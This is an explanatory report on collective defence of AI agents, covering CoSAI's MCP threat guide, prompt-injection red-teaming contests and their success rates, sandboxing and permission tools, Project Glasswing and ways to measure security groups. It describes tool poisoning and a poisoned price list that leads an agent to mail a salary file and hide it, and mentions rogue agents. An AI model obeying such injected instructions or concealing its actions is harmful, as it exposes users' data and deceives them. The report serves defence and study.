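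The researchers then calculated cost-effectiveness as importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1)). They added 1 because a new project would share the credit with the existing ones. The table shows some of the scores. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.9 | 0.18 |
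| Government intelligence for AI developers | 46.8 | 0.14 |
| Permission frameworks for agents | 46.0 | 0.03 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.8 | 1.74 |
| Risk management framework for agents | 33.1 | 0.84 |
| Specifications for top-tier red teaming | 18.0 | 1.27 |
| Incident response recommendations | 11.5 | 1.00 |
| Public hub of security resources | 8.8 | 2.29 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite. The resource hub came first for cost-effectiveness because it would take little effort and few others were building one, although the participants didn't think it very important. They thought permission frameworks were far more important, but the combined figure for effort and existing work was about 400 times the hub's.

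The exact order of the projects means little because the scoring gave so much weight to 5s. Before averaging, the researchers converted the scores of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. A project would get 10 points if all 14 participants gave it a 4, but about 43 if six gave it a 5 and eight gave it a 3, despite a lower average on the original scale. One participant changing a 4 to a 5 adds at least six points, so two people could have moved the project ranked tenth in importance to the top.

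Some contributors also had money at stake. Irregular sells red teaming and auditing, and its staff, including two co-founders who own shares in the company, helped design the study. Another contributor co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for overseeing agents. The paper discloses these interests in detail, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The high scores for red teaming and auditing may still be right, but a group should get a second opinion before basing its plans on them.

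An earlier roadmap, *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025), sets out the results of a workshop that the funder Schmidt Sciences held with RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. It is only partly independent of the 2026 study, since two of its three authors worked on both. The roadmap has three aims: to protect agents from attackers, the data and goals that users entrust to agents, and everyone else from malicious agents.

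The roadmap is more useful to an engineer because it breaks these aims into tasks and labels each as an open problem, research, engineering or communication. One engineering task is to create a "bill of materials" that lists every component in an agent, so that a company could check within minutes whether any of its agents contained a faulty document tool. The workshop's participants complained repeatedly that researchers could not compare results without a standard testing environment.

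A particular group cannot choose its projects from either ranking alone. Companies cannot adopt a national deterrence strategy, for example, and a single university could run a resource hub without an industry group. A group of competitors is most useful for work that needs knowledge no member has on its own, such as how a protocol fails in many different products or which attacks work on everyone's models.

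### CoSAI's guide to MCP

CoSAI's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), for example, drew on such knowledge. Its editors came from NVIDIA, Anthropic and Google, and its contributors from companies including Amazon, IBM, Cisco and PayPal. OASIS Open (2026) announced the paper in late January.

The contributors sort what they call "nearly forty" threats into 12 categories, from weak identity checks to missing logs, though their count by type comes to 34. Seven threats arise from MCP's design, and eight are known threats that take a different form or get worse with MCP. The other 19, more than half, are conventional threats, such as stolen credentials, that security teams already know how to handle.

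One of the seven is tool poisoning. When an agent connects to an MCP connector, the connector sends it a list of tools, each described in ordinary language. The model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to use, so whoever writes a description can put text in front of the model even if nobody uses that tool. An attacker could offer a working currency converter whose description also contains instructions to the model. The worker only has to connect the tool, whereas in the price list attack somebody had to send the worker a document.

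CoSAI's contributors classify this as a failure to separate data from instructions. Their recommended controls apply at different times:

- **Before connecting.** The company connects only to approved tools that have passed a documented security review, and checks the digital signature on their code.
- **When the description arrives.** The agent's software treats it as untrusted, requires a strict format and scans it for injected instructions.
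- **While the tool runs.** The tool stays in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with as few permissions as possible.
- **Before a risky action.** A person confirms the action, and ordinary users cannot switch this step off.
- **Afterwards.** Logs show which tool the agent chose, with what settings and in response to which prompt.

Each of these controls has gaps. A signature identifies who published the code, but an attacker can sign a malicious tool too. Scanners miss some injections, and the paper lists users' habit of approving everything as a separate threat. A sandbox works even if nobody recognises the attack, but it only contains the poisoned tool. The currency converter's description might still lead the model to misuse the mail tool, which runs normally outside the sandbox, so the company would also have to limit what the mail tool can send.

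The paper recommends that companies verify signatures on all connectors, keep an inventory of them, track every component, search for unauthorised ones and run everything in specially protected hardware. This is a lot of work, which a bank might manage but a firm with two IT staff will not. The smaller firm would probably gain most from a short list of approved tools, each with one narrow purpose, because this needs little equipment and reduces the other work.

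In January, CoSAI recommended that tools on the user's own machine use a local connection and run in a sandbox. OX Security criticised that type of connection three months later. Developers who followed CoSAI's advice straight away would have had some protection before the dispute became public.

### Identity, incidents and two shorter guides

CoSAI left a full treatment of agents' identity to a later paper, which it published in April 2026. In the price list case, the agent used the worker's account, so the mail system's log lists the worker as the sender of the salary file. If the agent also passes the worker's credentials to its tools, each tool can act as the worker too.

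The MCP paper already describes a way to avoid this. The agent exchanges the worker's credential at an identity service for a new one that expires quickly and permits only the current task, such as reading supplier documents. The mail tool would reject that credential. The service's records would also show who requested the action and how it was authorised, so an investigator could tell whether the worker or the agent had sent the file.

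CoSAI's incident response framework, published in October 2025, adapts the usual steps of an investigation to AI systems. Investigators who follow it need records that include the agent's prompt, because they cannot reconstruct why the agent acted without it. A revision could draw on much better evidence from the publicly known break-ins of 2026.

OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from December 2025, covers hijacking an agent's goal, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of June 2026 instead describes the controls that developers use at each layer of an agent.

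| Guide | How it is arranged | Where the price list fits | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI's MCP paper | Threats, with controls for each category | Instructions hidden in content that a tool retrieves | Engineers who connect agents to tools |
| OWASP's top ten | Ten risks | A hijacked goal, then misuse of the mail tool | Developers who need a checklist |
| Frontier Model Forum's brief | Model, surrounding system, harness and tools | Prompt injection, with different controls at each layer | Companies deciding which layer to strengthen |

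The guides also differ on agents that misbehave without an attacker. OWASP counts rogue agents among its ten risks. The forum focuses on attacks but notes that many of the same controls also limit accidents. CoSAI's MCP paper leaves out model alignment except where it affects security. A company that read only that paper would learn little about agents misbehaving on their own, which was behind most of the known break-ins of 2026.

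The forum's brief describes a design called CaMeL, which can stop an injection without recognising it. The system first turns the user's request into a small program. For the office worker, this might be "fetch this week's supplier documents, summarise them, show the summary". An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Text from the price list can end up in the summary, but it cannot add a step that mails a file, because the program is already fixed. The protection is therefore a rule and doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

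However, this design works poorly when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. If the worker says "do whatever the supplier asks", the agent's steps depend on untrusted text from the start. The forum also leaves open how much human approval helps, since people who approve every request without checking it may create only an illusion of oversight.

### Why pool attack tests?

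A company that follows all this guidance still doesn't know how often its agent would obey a poisoned document. It can test this by attacking the agent, but its testers will mostly try attacks they already know. If five developers each knew 30 per cent of the types of attack that work, and their knowledge was independent, together they would know about 83 per cent. Real testers read the same papers, so their knowledge overlaps and the gain would be smaller, but each would still learn from the others.

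A shared test also lets customers compare products. If one developer reports that 1 per cent of attacks succeed and another reports 4 per cent, the first may have a safer model, or its testers may have been less skilled. The figures are much easier to compare if the same people attacked both models under the same rules.

Developers can spoil a shared test by training their models on it. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou argued that fixed tests create a false sense of security because their attacks don't adapt to the defence. Zou co-founded Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, so the argument also favours its business. The argument is still reasonable, because a real attacker whose first attempt fails will try something else.

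### Two public competitions

In spring 2025 Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest in which people attacked agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson, 2025) describes 44 realistic scenarios in which contestants tried to make agents break their rules, for example by giving out private data or making forbidden payments. According to Gray Swan (2025), the prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 for each successful attack. That figure doesn't count the contestants' time, but it suggests that large numbers of working attacks are cheap to obtain.

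In March 2026, Gray Swan published the results of a newer contest, which it designed with the British institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Contestants hid instructions in material that agents would read while using tools, writing code or operating a computer. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and concealed it from the user, as happened to the office worker who received an accurate summary and no warning.

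The table's 2025 contestant count comes from The Decoder, and its 2026 figures come from the paper on the newer contest, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026).

| | 2025 contest | 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| Contestants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | More than 271,000 |
| Successful attacks | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Overall success rate | 3.4% | 3.2% |

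The two contests used different models and tasks, and the newer one defined success more strictly, so their similar overall rates do not show that agents made no progress over the year. The differences between models are more informative. Contestants succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts against the most robust model and 8.5 per cent against the weakest. Even at the lower rate, a poisoned price list sent to a thousand firms would succeed at about five of them.

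Robustness depended more on a model's family and how its developer had trained it than on its general ability. Customers therefore cannot assume that the most capable model is the safest. This also means that some developers know something about training that others don't, and they will probably find it easier to share attacks than to share that knowledge.

An attack on one model can also work on another, which is called transfer. Attacks that beat the most robust models worked on others 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. A joint group with a limited budget should therefore have its testers concentrate on the hardest model to break. If they succeed, they should warn every developer, since most other models may well have the same weakness.

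These percentages are a poor forecast of real attacks. Contestants could see the agent's whole conversation, while an outsider who sends the agent a price list usually cannot. But criminals may have more time and a bigger reward. Developers have since replaced many of the models. The organisers plan to repeat the test regularly, and developers could judge their progress better from a series of rounds with the same rules than from these two.

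### Tools that restrict and tools that record

Companies can also share working software. By August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance had contributed dozens of tools, which NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* groups by function. Three of them would have been relevant to the price list.

NVIDIA's OpenShell restricts what an agent can reach. Each agent runs in its own sandbox, and the surrounding system enforces the security policy. NVIDIA emphasises that the agent cannot access the policy, so even if an injection leads the model to try to change a rule, it cannot do so. If outgoing connections had been limited to approved addresses, the salary file would have stayed in the company whatever the model wrote.

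Cedar, from Amazon, is a language for writing permissions. A company might write one rule that lets an agent read supplier documents and another that forbids it to open payroll files. The agent's software checks each action against the rules, and the same request always gets the same answer under the same rules. Engineers can also analyse a set of rules before using it, for example to find out whether any combination would let an agent open the payroll files. This is much harder when the permissions are scattered across the settings of ten tools.

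Uber's ADR records what agents do and reconstructs the chain from a prompt through the model's reasoning and tool calls to the result. An investigator could use it to see that the agent read the price list just before it fetched the salary file. Uber uses ADR on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day across 30,000 devices. A quick check covers the sessions, and a slower one examines the suspicious ones. If the quick check flagged one session in a thousand, the slower one would have about 200 to examine each day. A system like this may detect an attack only after the file has been taken, so a company also needs restrictions.

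The alliance's contribution is clearest where the tools work together. Cisco has built a layer of controls on top of OpenShell, and Okta is developing examples of how agents inside OpenShell can connect securely to business software. Many of the other tools would exist without the alliance. These accounts come from the tools' makers, who have reason to describe them favourably. A useful test would be to give contestants in the next red-teaming competition an agent running inside OpenShell and count how many attacks still cause harm.

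Developers could use Microsoft's RAMPART to bring results from the competitions into their everyday engineering. It turns red-team findings and real incidents into tests that run again whenever the software changes. For example, a developer that had fixed the white-text problem in its document tool would find out if a later update brought it back.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic started a different kind of joint defence, Project Glasswing. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The aim was to let these organisations repair their software before attackers had a similar model. The project looks for flaws in ordinary software rather than in agents' behaviour, but agents depend on that software. Many of the partners also belong to the groups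 working on agent security.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks among Project Glasswing's first partners. There were about 50 first partners in total, including other organisations that maintain important software. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They came from over 15 countries and from sectors such as energy, water and healthcare, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

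Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that its partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 400 of these, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. A company that scans its own code can have its own engineers fix the flaws.

It has been much harder to get flaws fixed in open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

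| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Many of the reports were recent, so the share should rise. But the reports averaged more than seven per project across 680 projects, many of which are maintained by volunteers. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

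Critics put the number of fixes even lower, at 217, but that figure comes from a separate public ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports the count, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, presents it as the result of the whole project, which can't be right because Mozilla alone fixed more. The ledger seems to lag behind the dashboard, as it gained only 15 fixes between September and November while the dashboard gained about 200.

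VulnCheck's criticism of the quality of the findings is stronger. By its count, the ledger contains more than 1,600 duplicates, which suggests that other people often find a flaw while Anthropic's report is waiting. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings as high or critical severity, while project maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent of the same findings.

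VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if flaws were fixed before attackers could exploit them, so it isn't enough to tell whether the danger was exaggerated.

### Who is left outside?

A company outside the project still benefits when Mozilla repairs Firefox, as long as the company installs the update. But it could not use Mythos Preview on payroll software it had written itself. The first partners were mostly large companies with good security teams, and companies with weaker teams had to wait. The June expansion added operators of essential services but still left out nearly everyone else.

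The backlog also puts outsiders at risk, because attackers might find flaws that Anthropic and its security firms have confirmed but not yet had time to report to the maintainers. NVIDIA argues, according to CDO Magazine, that defenders need advanced AI they can run themselves, and that argument applies here too.

Anthropic answers that nobody, itself included, had safeguards good enough to release such a model safely, and that attackers would have received it on the same day as defenders. This seems a good reason for a head start, though not for a long one. On 9 June, nine weeks after the project began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Nine weeks is less than the 90 days that maintainers normally get to fix a flaw, so some who received a report in the first week could still have been working on it when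 the public model arrived. Protection would then have depended on the model's safeguards.

Anthropic alone also chooses the partners, and it has a commercial interest. The Decoder notes that Anthropic sells a product that protects code from the kind of model it was warning about. OpenAI announced its own programme, Daybreak, in May. A company that both developers left out had no neutral body to ask for access.

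### When publishing helps attackers

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that Anthropic refused to release details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic replies that releasing details of unrepaired flaws would put users at risk. Every group that produces defensive work faces a similar conflict between letting people check its claims and protecting users, and a simple calculation shows when publication is likely to help.

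Suppose 1,000 firms use a document tool, and a group learns that changing one setting in it stops hidden text from reaching an agent. If the group says nothing, 100 firms happen to change the setting and attackers succeed against 2 per cent of the other 900, leaving 18 victims. If it publishes a full account of the attack, 600 firms change the setting, but attackers now succeed against 10 per cent of the remaining 400, leaving 40 victims. Publishing the full account would reduce the number of victims only if more than 820 firms changed the setting in time.

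A better option than either of these is for the group to name the setting without explaining how the attack works. If 600 firms still acted and attackers succeeded at only 4 per cent of the other 400, there would be 16 victims. The best option is for the tool's maker to change the default for everyone before the group publishes anything. These numbers are invented, and a real group would have to guess them, but it can often tell whether defenders need details of the attack or only the fix.

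Groups mostly use fixed rules to decide how and when to disclose flaws, to avoid arguing over each case. Anthropic normally publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic aims for seven days. When the same pattern of flaw affects many projects, it tries to inform them all before publishing. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, it tries to bring in an outside coordinator.

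While a flaw must stay secret, Anthropic publishes a hash in its ledger, which is a short code calculated from the full description of the finding. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the text has not changed. This answers part of Schneier's objection, but a hash cannot show that a finding is serious. VulnCheck could make its comparison with the maintainers' judgements only after Anthropic had released more information.

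Too much secrecy can also cause problems. Glasswing's partners at first signed confidentiality terms they had asked for themselves. By May these terms were hindering the sharing of findings, and Anthropic changed them to let partners share with other companies, governments and the press. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* suggests that keeping Anthropic at the centre of every disclosure could have created a bottleneck.

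CoSAI has less need of such rules because its contributors write in public. They describe types of attack and the controls against them, and can leave out working examples. Organisers of red-teaming contests have a harder decision because they collect thousands of working attacks. Attacks that beat the strongest models are the most useful to developers, but also the most dangerous to publish because they transfer so well to other models. It seems best to give these attacks to the developers privately and publish the success rates.

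The risk of publishing a security tool depends on what the tool does. An attacker who reads the code of OpenShell or a company's Cedar rules learns what is forbidden, but well-written rules still block it. Publishing a classifier that detects prompt injections is riskier, because an attacker can test attacks on a private copy until one gets through. Other companies can still use the classifier, but they should not rely on it alone.

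Tools that find flaws are the most difficult case. Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) describes Microsoft's contribution, MDASH, which coordinates several agents to find software defects and demonstrate that they are exploitable. Capital One, Cloudflare and Visa have also released flaw-finding tools. Defenders outnumber attackers and can scan their own code before shipping it, and capable attackers can build such tools anyway. But Glasswing's figures show that maintainers already receive reports much faster than they can fix the flaws. Another good scanner makes software safer at companies with engineers to spare, but for a project with two volunteers it may mainly add to the number of known but unrepaired flaws. A group that releases a scanner should therefore also help pay for the repairs.

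## Judging whether a group improves security

Project Glasswing looks like a great success if judged by the 37,966 possible flaws on its dashboard, but perhaps not if judged by the 629 known patches. Groups choose which numbers to publish about themselves, so outsiders must decide what to count before judging whether a group improves security.

### Activity, use, effect and outcome

A group's activity is what it does itself, such as recruiting members and publishing papers. Use is what other people do with the results. An effect is a change in how well defenders work, for example when they find or repair problems faster. An outcome is a change in harm, meaning fewer or smaller incidents. Activity is the easiest to count, but people set up security groups to improve outcomes.

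When companies in a group warn each other about attacks on their agents, the simplest measure of activity is the number of reports they file. That total can hide how few members take part. A group of 40 companies might file 120 reports in a year, an average of three each, with 84 from one large developer, 36 from 12 other members and none from the remaining 27. The share of members that filed at least one report, here about a third, would describe the group better, although members could raise it by filing trivial reports.

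Suppose the group advises members to turn on a setting that holds back agents' mail to unfamiliar addresses, and 30 members run agents that can send mail. The group can measure use by asking how many of the 30 have the setting on after 90 days. Suppose 18 do, or 60 per cent. If six of those already had it on before the advice came out, at most 12 companies changed anything. Some may also have turned it on in only one department, so the group should ask how many agents the setting covers.

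To measure its effect, the group can count the days between its first warning about an attack and the moment each targeted member blocks it. Suppose a poisoned price list reaches 20 members. Nine block it after a median of two days, but the other 11 never notice it, so the typical member has no protection. The group has to include those 11 in its figures, which means asking every member to search its logs afterwards.

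Incidents per million agent tasks is a usable measure of outcome. If members had 12 incidents last year and 15 this year, while their agents' work grew from 4 million tasks to 10 million, the rate halved from 3 to 1.5. But the rate may also have halved at companies outside the group because developers trained their models better. Comparing members with similar non-members would help, though companies that join security groups are probably more careful to begin with.

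The number of successful attacks also depends on how often attackers try. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* cites an estimate by the security firm CrowdStrike that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89 per cent in 2025. If defenders halved the success rate of attacks in such a year, the number of successful attacks would fall by only about 5 per cent.

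Serious incidents are also too rare to be a good test of a small group. If a group has 40 members and each has one serious incident every five years on average, the group should expect eight a year, and chance will often move that count up or down by three. A group that prevented a quarter of these incidents would need roughly a decade of data to show that the drop was not luck.

Red-teaming contests can fill part of this gap because they produce many attempts. If members' agents followed 400 of 10,000 prompt injections in one round and 200 of 10,000 comparable ones in the next, luck could not explain the difference. The agents might still fail against a criminal who thinks of a better attack than the contestants did.

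### The US government's indicator programme

The 2015 law on sharing cyber information required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to build a system for exchanging threat indicators. The department's cyber agency, CISA, has run the system, Automated Indicator Sharing, since 2016. A participant's computers send it details such as an attacker's network address, and it passes them on to the other participants. The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the department's work, has reviewed the programme several times.

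The auditors found that participation and the volume of shared information both rose in 2019 and 2020, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. By those measures alone the programme was doing well, but the quality of the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", and participants said most indicators lacked the context they needed to act. Few participants contributed indicators of their own, and CISA was short of staff.

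Activity then fell too, with participants dropping from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022 and the number of shared indicators falling by 93 per cent. SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA* attributes the fall in indicators mainly to one federal agency, which stopped sharing because of security concerns. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports only that CISA blamed this agency for part of the fall. If SC Media is right, that agency alone had been supplying close to half of the indicators or more.

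According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, auditors also blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants, and found that information about the programme's funding was missing. CISA promised to revive the programme. In a later review, covering 2023 and 2024, DHS OIG concluded that CISA had met the law's requirements but had no final plan for the system. It recommended that CISA decide whether to keep the system after 30 September 2025, when the law was due to expire.

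The 93 per cent fall does not measure the effect on participants' safety, because losing ten good warnings might do more harm than losing a million addresses that nobody could use. None of these figures shows whether any participant suffered fewer break-ins, even though the programme had run for years and had its own auditors. A young group with a few paid staff is unlikely to measure this any better unless it decides at the start what to record.

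### How much do shared lists add?

The academic study *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared the contents of 47 lists of hostile network addresses and eight lists of malware fingerprints, from both public and commercial sources. Most lists had few entries in common, even when they were supposed to cover the same kind of threat.

When lists of hostile addresses have few entries in common, combining them gives a company many more entries, but the small overlap also suggests that the lists miss many addresses. Suppose two lists each contain 1,000 addresses and have 25 in common. The first list then contains 2.5 per cent of the second. If the second is a fair sample of all hostile addresses, the first also contains about 2.5 per cent of the total, which must be about 40,000. The two lists together would cover less than 5 per cent. This is only a rough estimate, because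 each compiler looks in different places and real lists are not fair samples. Still, a group that pools ten lists should not assume that it sees most attacks.

Paying for information doesn't solve the problem. Researchers at Dutch and German universities compared two commercial services with four free lists and found little overlap, according to Dark Reading's *Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds*. When both commercial services reported the same indicator, the second report came a month after the first on average. The researchers also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid services. *A different cup of TI?* (2020) reports that these customers worried more about saving their analysts' time than about missed threats, and mostly judged the services informally. A group that surveys its members may therefore learn that its alerts are convenient without learning whether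 they help detect threats.

The best test of a large open community comes from the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which volunteers formed in 2020 to stop criminals from exploiting the pandemic. It had more than 4,000 members and published a free blocklist of malicious web domains. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) found in *Helping hands* that the coalition mostly collected information that the security industry already had.

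The coalition's quality check was partly responsible. To avoid blocking innocent sites, the coalition automatically checked each suggested domain against existing security products, and many of the members' suggestions failed. This kept false alarms low but favoured domains that somebody had already detected. Only between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent of the domains on the list were related to COVID-19.

The few pandemic-related domains were the most valuable part of the coalition's list because most of them were new. Existing detection systems had already flagged 25.1 per cent of these domains when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4 per cent of the whole list. But in a list of 10,000 domains, only about 105 to 270 would have been both pandemic-related and new.

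An exchange for agent security could easily repeat this mistake if its analysts accept only injections that existing classifiers recognise, because members would then mostly receive attacks they can already block. The exchange should instead check unfamiliar attacks by trying them on a test agent. It could also ask recipients of each alert whether they already knew about the attack, and publish the share who did not. That share is a better measure than the number of alerts.

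More recently, *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 6 million records from ten public sources. Malware fingerprints and web addresses made up more than 90 per cent of the records, and only 0.09 per cent of the indicators came with a rule for detecting the attack. People had evidently shared what was easy to export. For agents, the text of an injection is easy to export, and it would be useful to share a control that stops the injection as well.

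### What today's groups can show

The table sorts some prominent public figures about joint work on agent security by the level they measure.

| Group or project | Public figure | Level | A more useful figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | More than 50 sponsors | Activity | Share of sponsors that check connectors' signatures, as its MCP guide recommends |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | More than 100 companies and dozens of tools | Activity | Number of companies running each tool, not counting its maker |
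| Uber's ADR, one of the alliance's tools | More than 200,000 agent sessions a day | Use, by its maker | Share of test attacks it detects before data leaves |
| Frontier Model Forum | Types of information shared, without numbers | Activity | Days between one member's finding and another member's fix |
| Project Glasswing | 629 known patches in open-source software | Effect | Median time from report to patch, and how many users installed it |
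| Gray Swan's 2026 contest | 3.2 per cent of attacks succeeded | A substitute for outcome | The same rate over several rounds with the same rules |

Glasswing has the best data on whether it improves security, although it looks for flaws in ordinary software and Anthropic runs it alone. The Frontier Model Forum has reported improvements but given no figures, and the Shared AI Findings Exchange does not seem to have started.

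The evidence on outcomes is the weakest. Sanmi Koyejo has admitted that nobody has compared incident rates at scale for controls like those in the AIUC-1 standard, and CoSAI or OWASP would face the same difficulty. The comparison would require knowing how many agents each company runs, how much work they do and how often they go wrong. Few companies will publish that, though an insurer could collect it from its customers.

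The older groups also did better at some levels than others. The Ransomware Task Force can show that its work was used, but not that it led to better outcomes. The Conficker Working Group was much better at containing the worm than at cleaning up infected machines.

A group can collect its own data on whether it improves security without waiting for an attack. In the emergency drill, the record keeper already notes the time of each decision. If a developer takes 50 minutes to recognise its own server in the first drill and 20 in the next, and the scenario was new each time, the group has learned something. Members could also agree to receive a harmless document with hidden text at an unannounced time. The organisers would know who received it, so they could count the companies that never noticed as well as those that reported it.

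### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026 more than 100 organisations published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned of a "limited window" before AI-enabled attacks became far more common. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks. Press reports first counted 116 organisations, then nearly 130 and later more than 150. The number of signatories measures activity, and signing requires very little of a company.

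According to Coker (2026), in *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*, the signatories asked every organisation to make security a priority for its leaders and replace old systems. They asked security firms to put AI into their products and make those products usable for operators of critical infrastructure. They asked governments to strengthen their arrangements for sharing information and give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities access to capable defensive AI. They also asked the leading AI developers to provide access to their models and help people use them.

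The letter also says developers should provide "significant funding" but names no amounts, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026). A developer that gives one hospital a free licence and one that spends $100 million could both claim to have met this request. OpenAI, which led the effort, and Anthropic were also making the request of themselves, but nobody could show that either had failed to meet it.

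According to CBS News, the letter suggests three ways to judge progress: the number of organisations protected, how fast defenders contain attacks, and whether repairs succeed. These are much better measures than a count of signatures, though the first mostly measures use, while the other two measure effect. Each would need a stricter definition. For example, a water utility that owns an AI scanner but has nobody to run it is hardly protected. Someone would also have to collect the figures from companies that have no duty to provide them.

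Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter* joked that the letter's warning came from the source of the danger. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations only weeks earlier. Many of the signatories sell the AI tools they want defenders to buy, and they asked governments to pay for some of the work.

Supporters can fairly answer that the companies with the most capable models also know the most about the danger. Writing for the security company Sophos in *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, Peterson explained that it signed the letter because cyber defence is a shared responsibility and openness makes the security community stronger. The letter may also help people who were not involved in writing it. A hospital's head of security can show it to a reluctant finance director, and a small utility can ask OpenAI or Microsoft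 what support is on offer. The signatories could show whether this happens often enough to matter by publishing the number of hospitals and utilities they have helped.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 gives outsiders more to check. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories: the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway; ten companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; and four civil society organisations. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes several of the promises in the table. The right-hand column lists evidence someone could look for a year after the signing.

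| Who promised | Promise | Evidence to look for by November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | Publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, in a shared public repository | Whether the repository exists, and whose results are missing |
| All signatories | Strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including losses of control | Days between discovering an incident and warning others |
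| Governments | Open confidential channels for whistleblowers | Whether each of the six has one |
| Developers | Let qualified independent experts evaluate their models | Whether the experts may publish what they find |
| Developers | Set up ways to interrupt their models | Whether an outsider has watched one work |
| Policymakers | Clarify who is liable for large-scale harm | A proposed law |

The signatories also agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, a promise they could fulfil with a single meeting. The promise about early warnings is the most relevant to agent security groups, because Hugging Face spent a week not knowing whose agents had broken in.

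The declaration has no binding deadlines or sanctions for signatories that break their promises, and it gives no international authority the power to order a model's suspension, according to Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global*. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but were not on the first list of signatories.

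Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's text (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). He objected that such agreements will never work without "teeth" and people to follow them up, because they haven't worked before.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* notes that the Paris programme included no follow-up from those companies. Several did publish frameworks, which suggests that a specific promise with a deadline can work without penalties. But companies that missed the deadline did not have to explain themselves at the summit.

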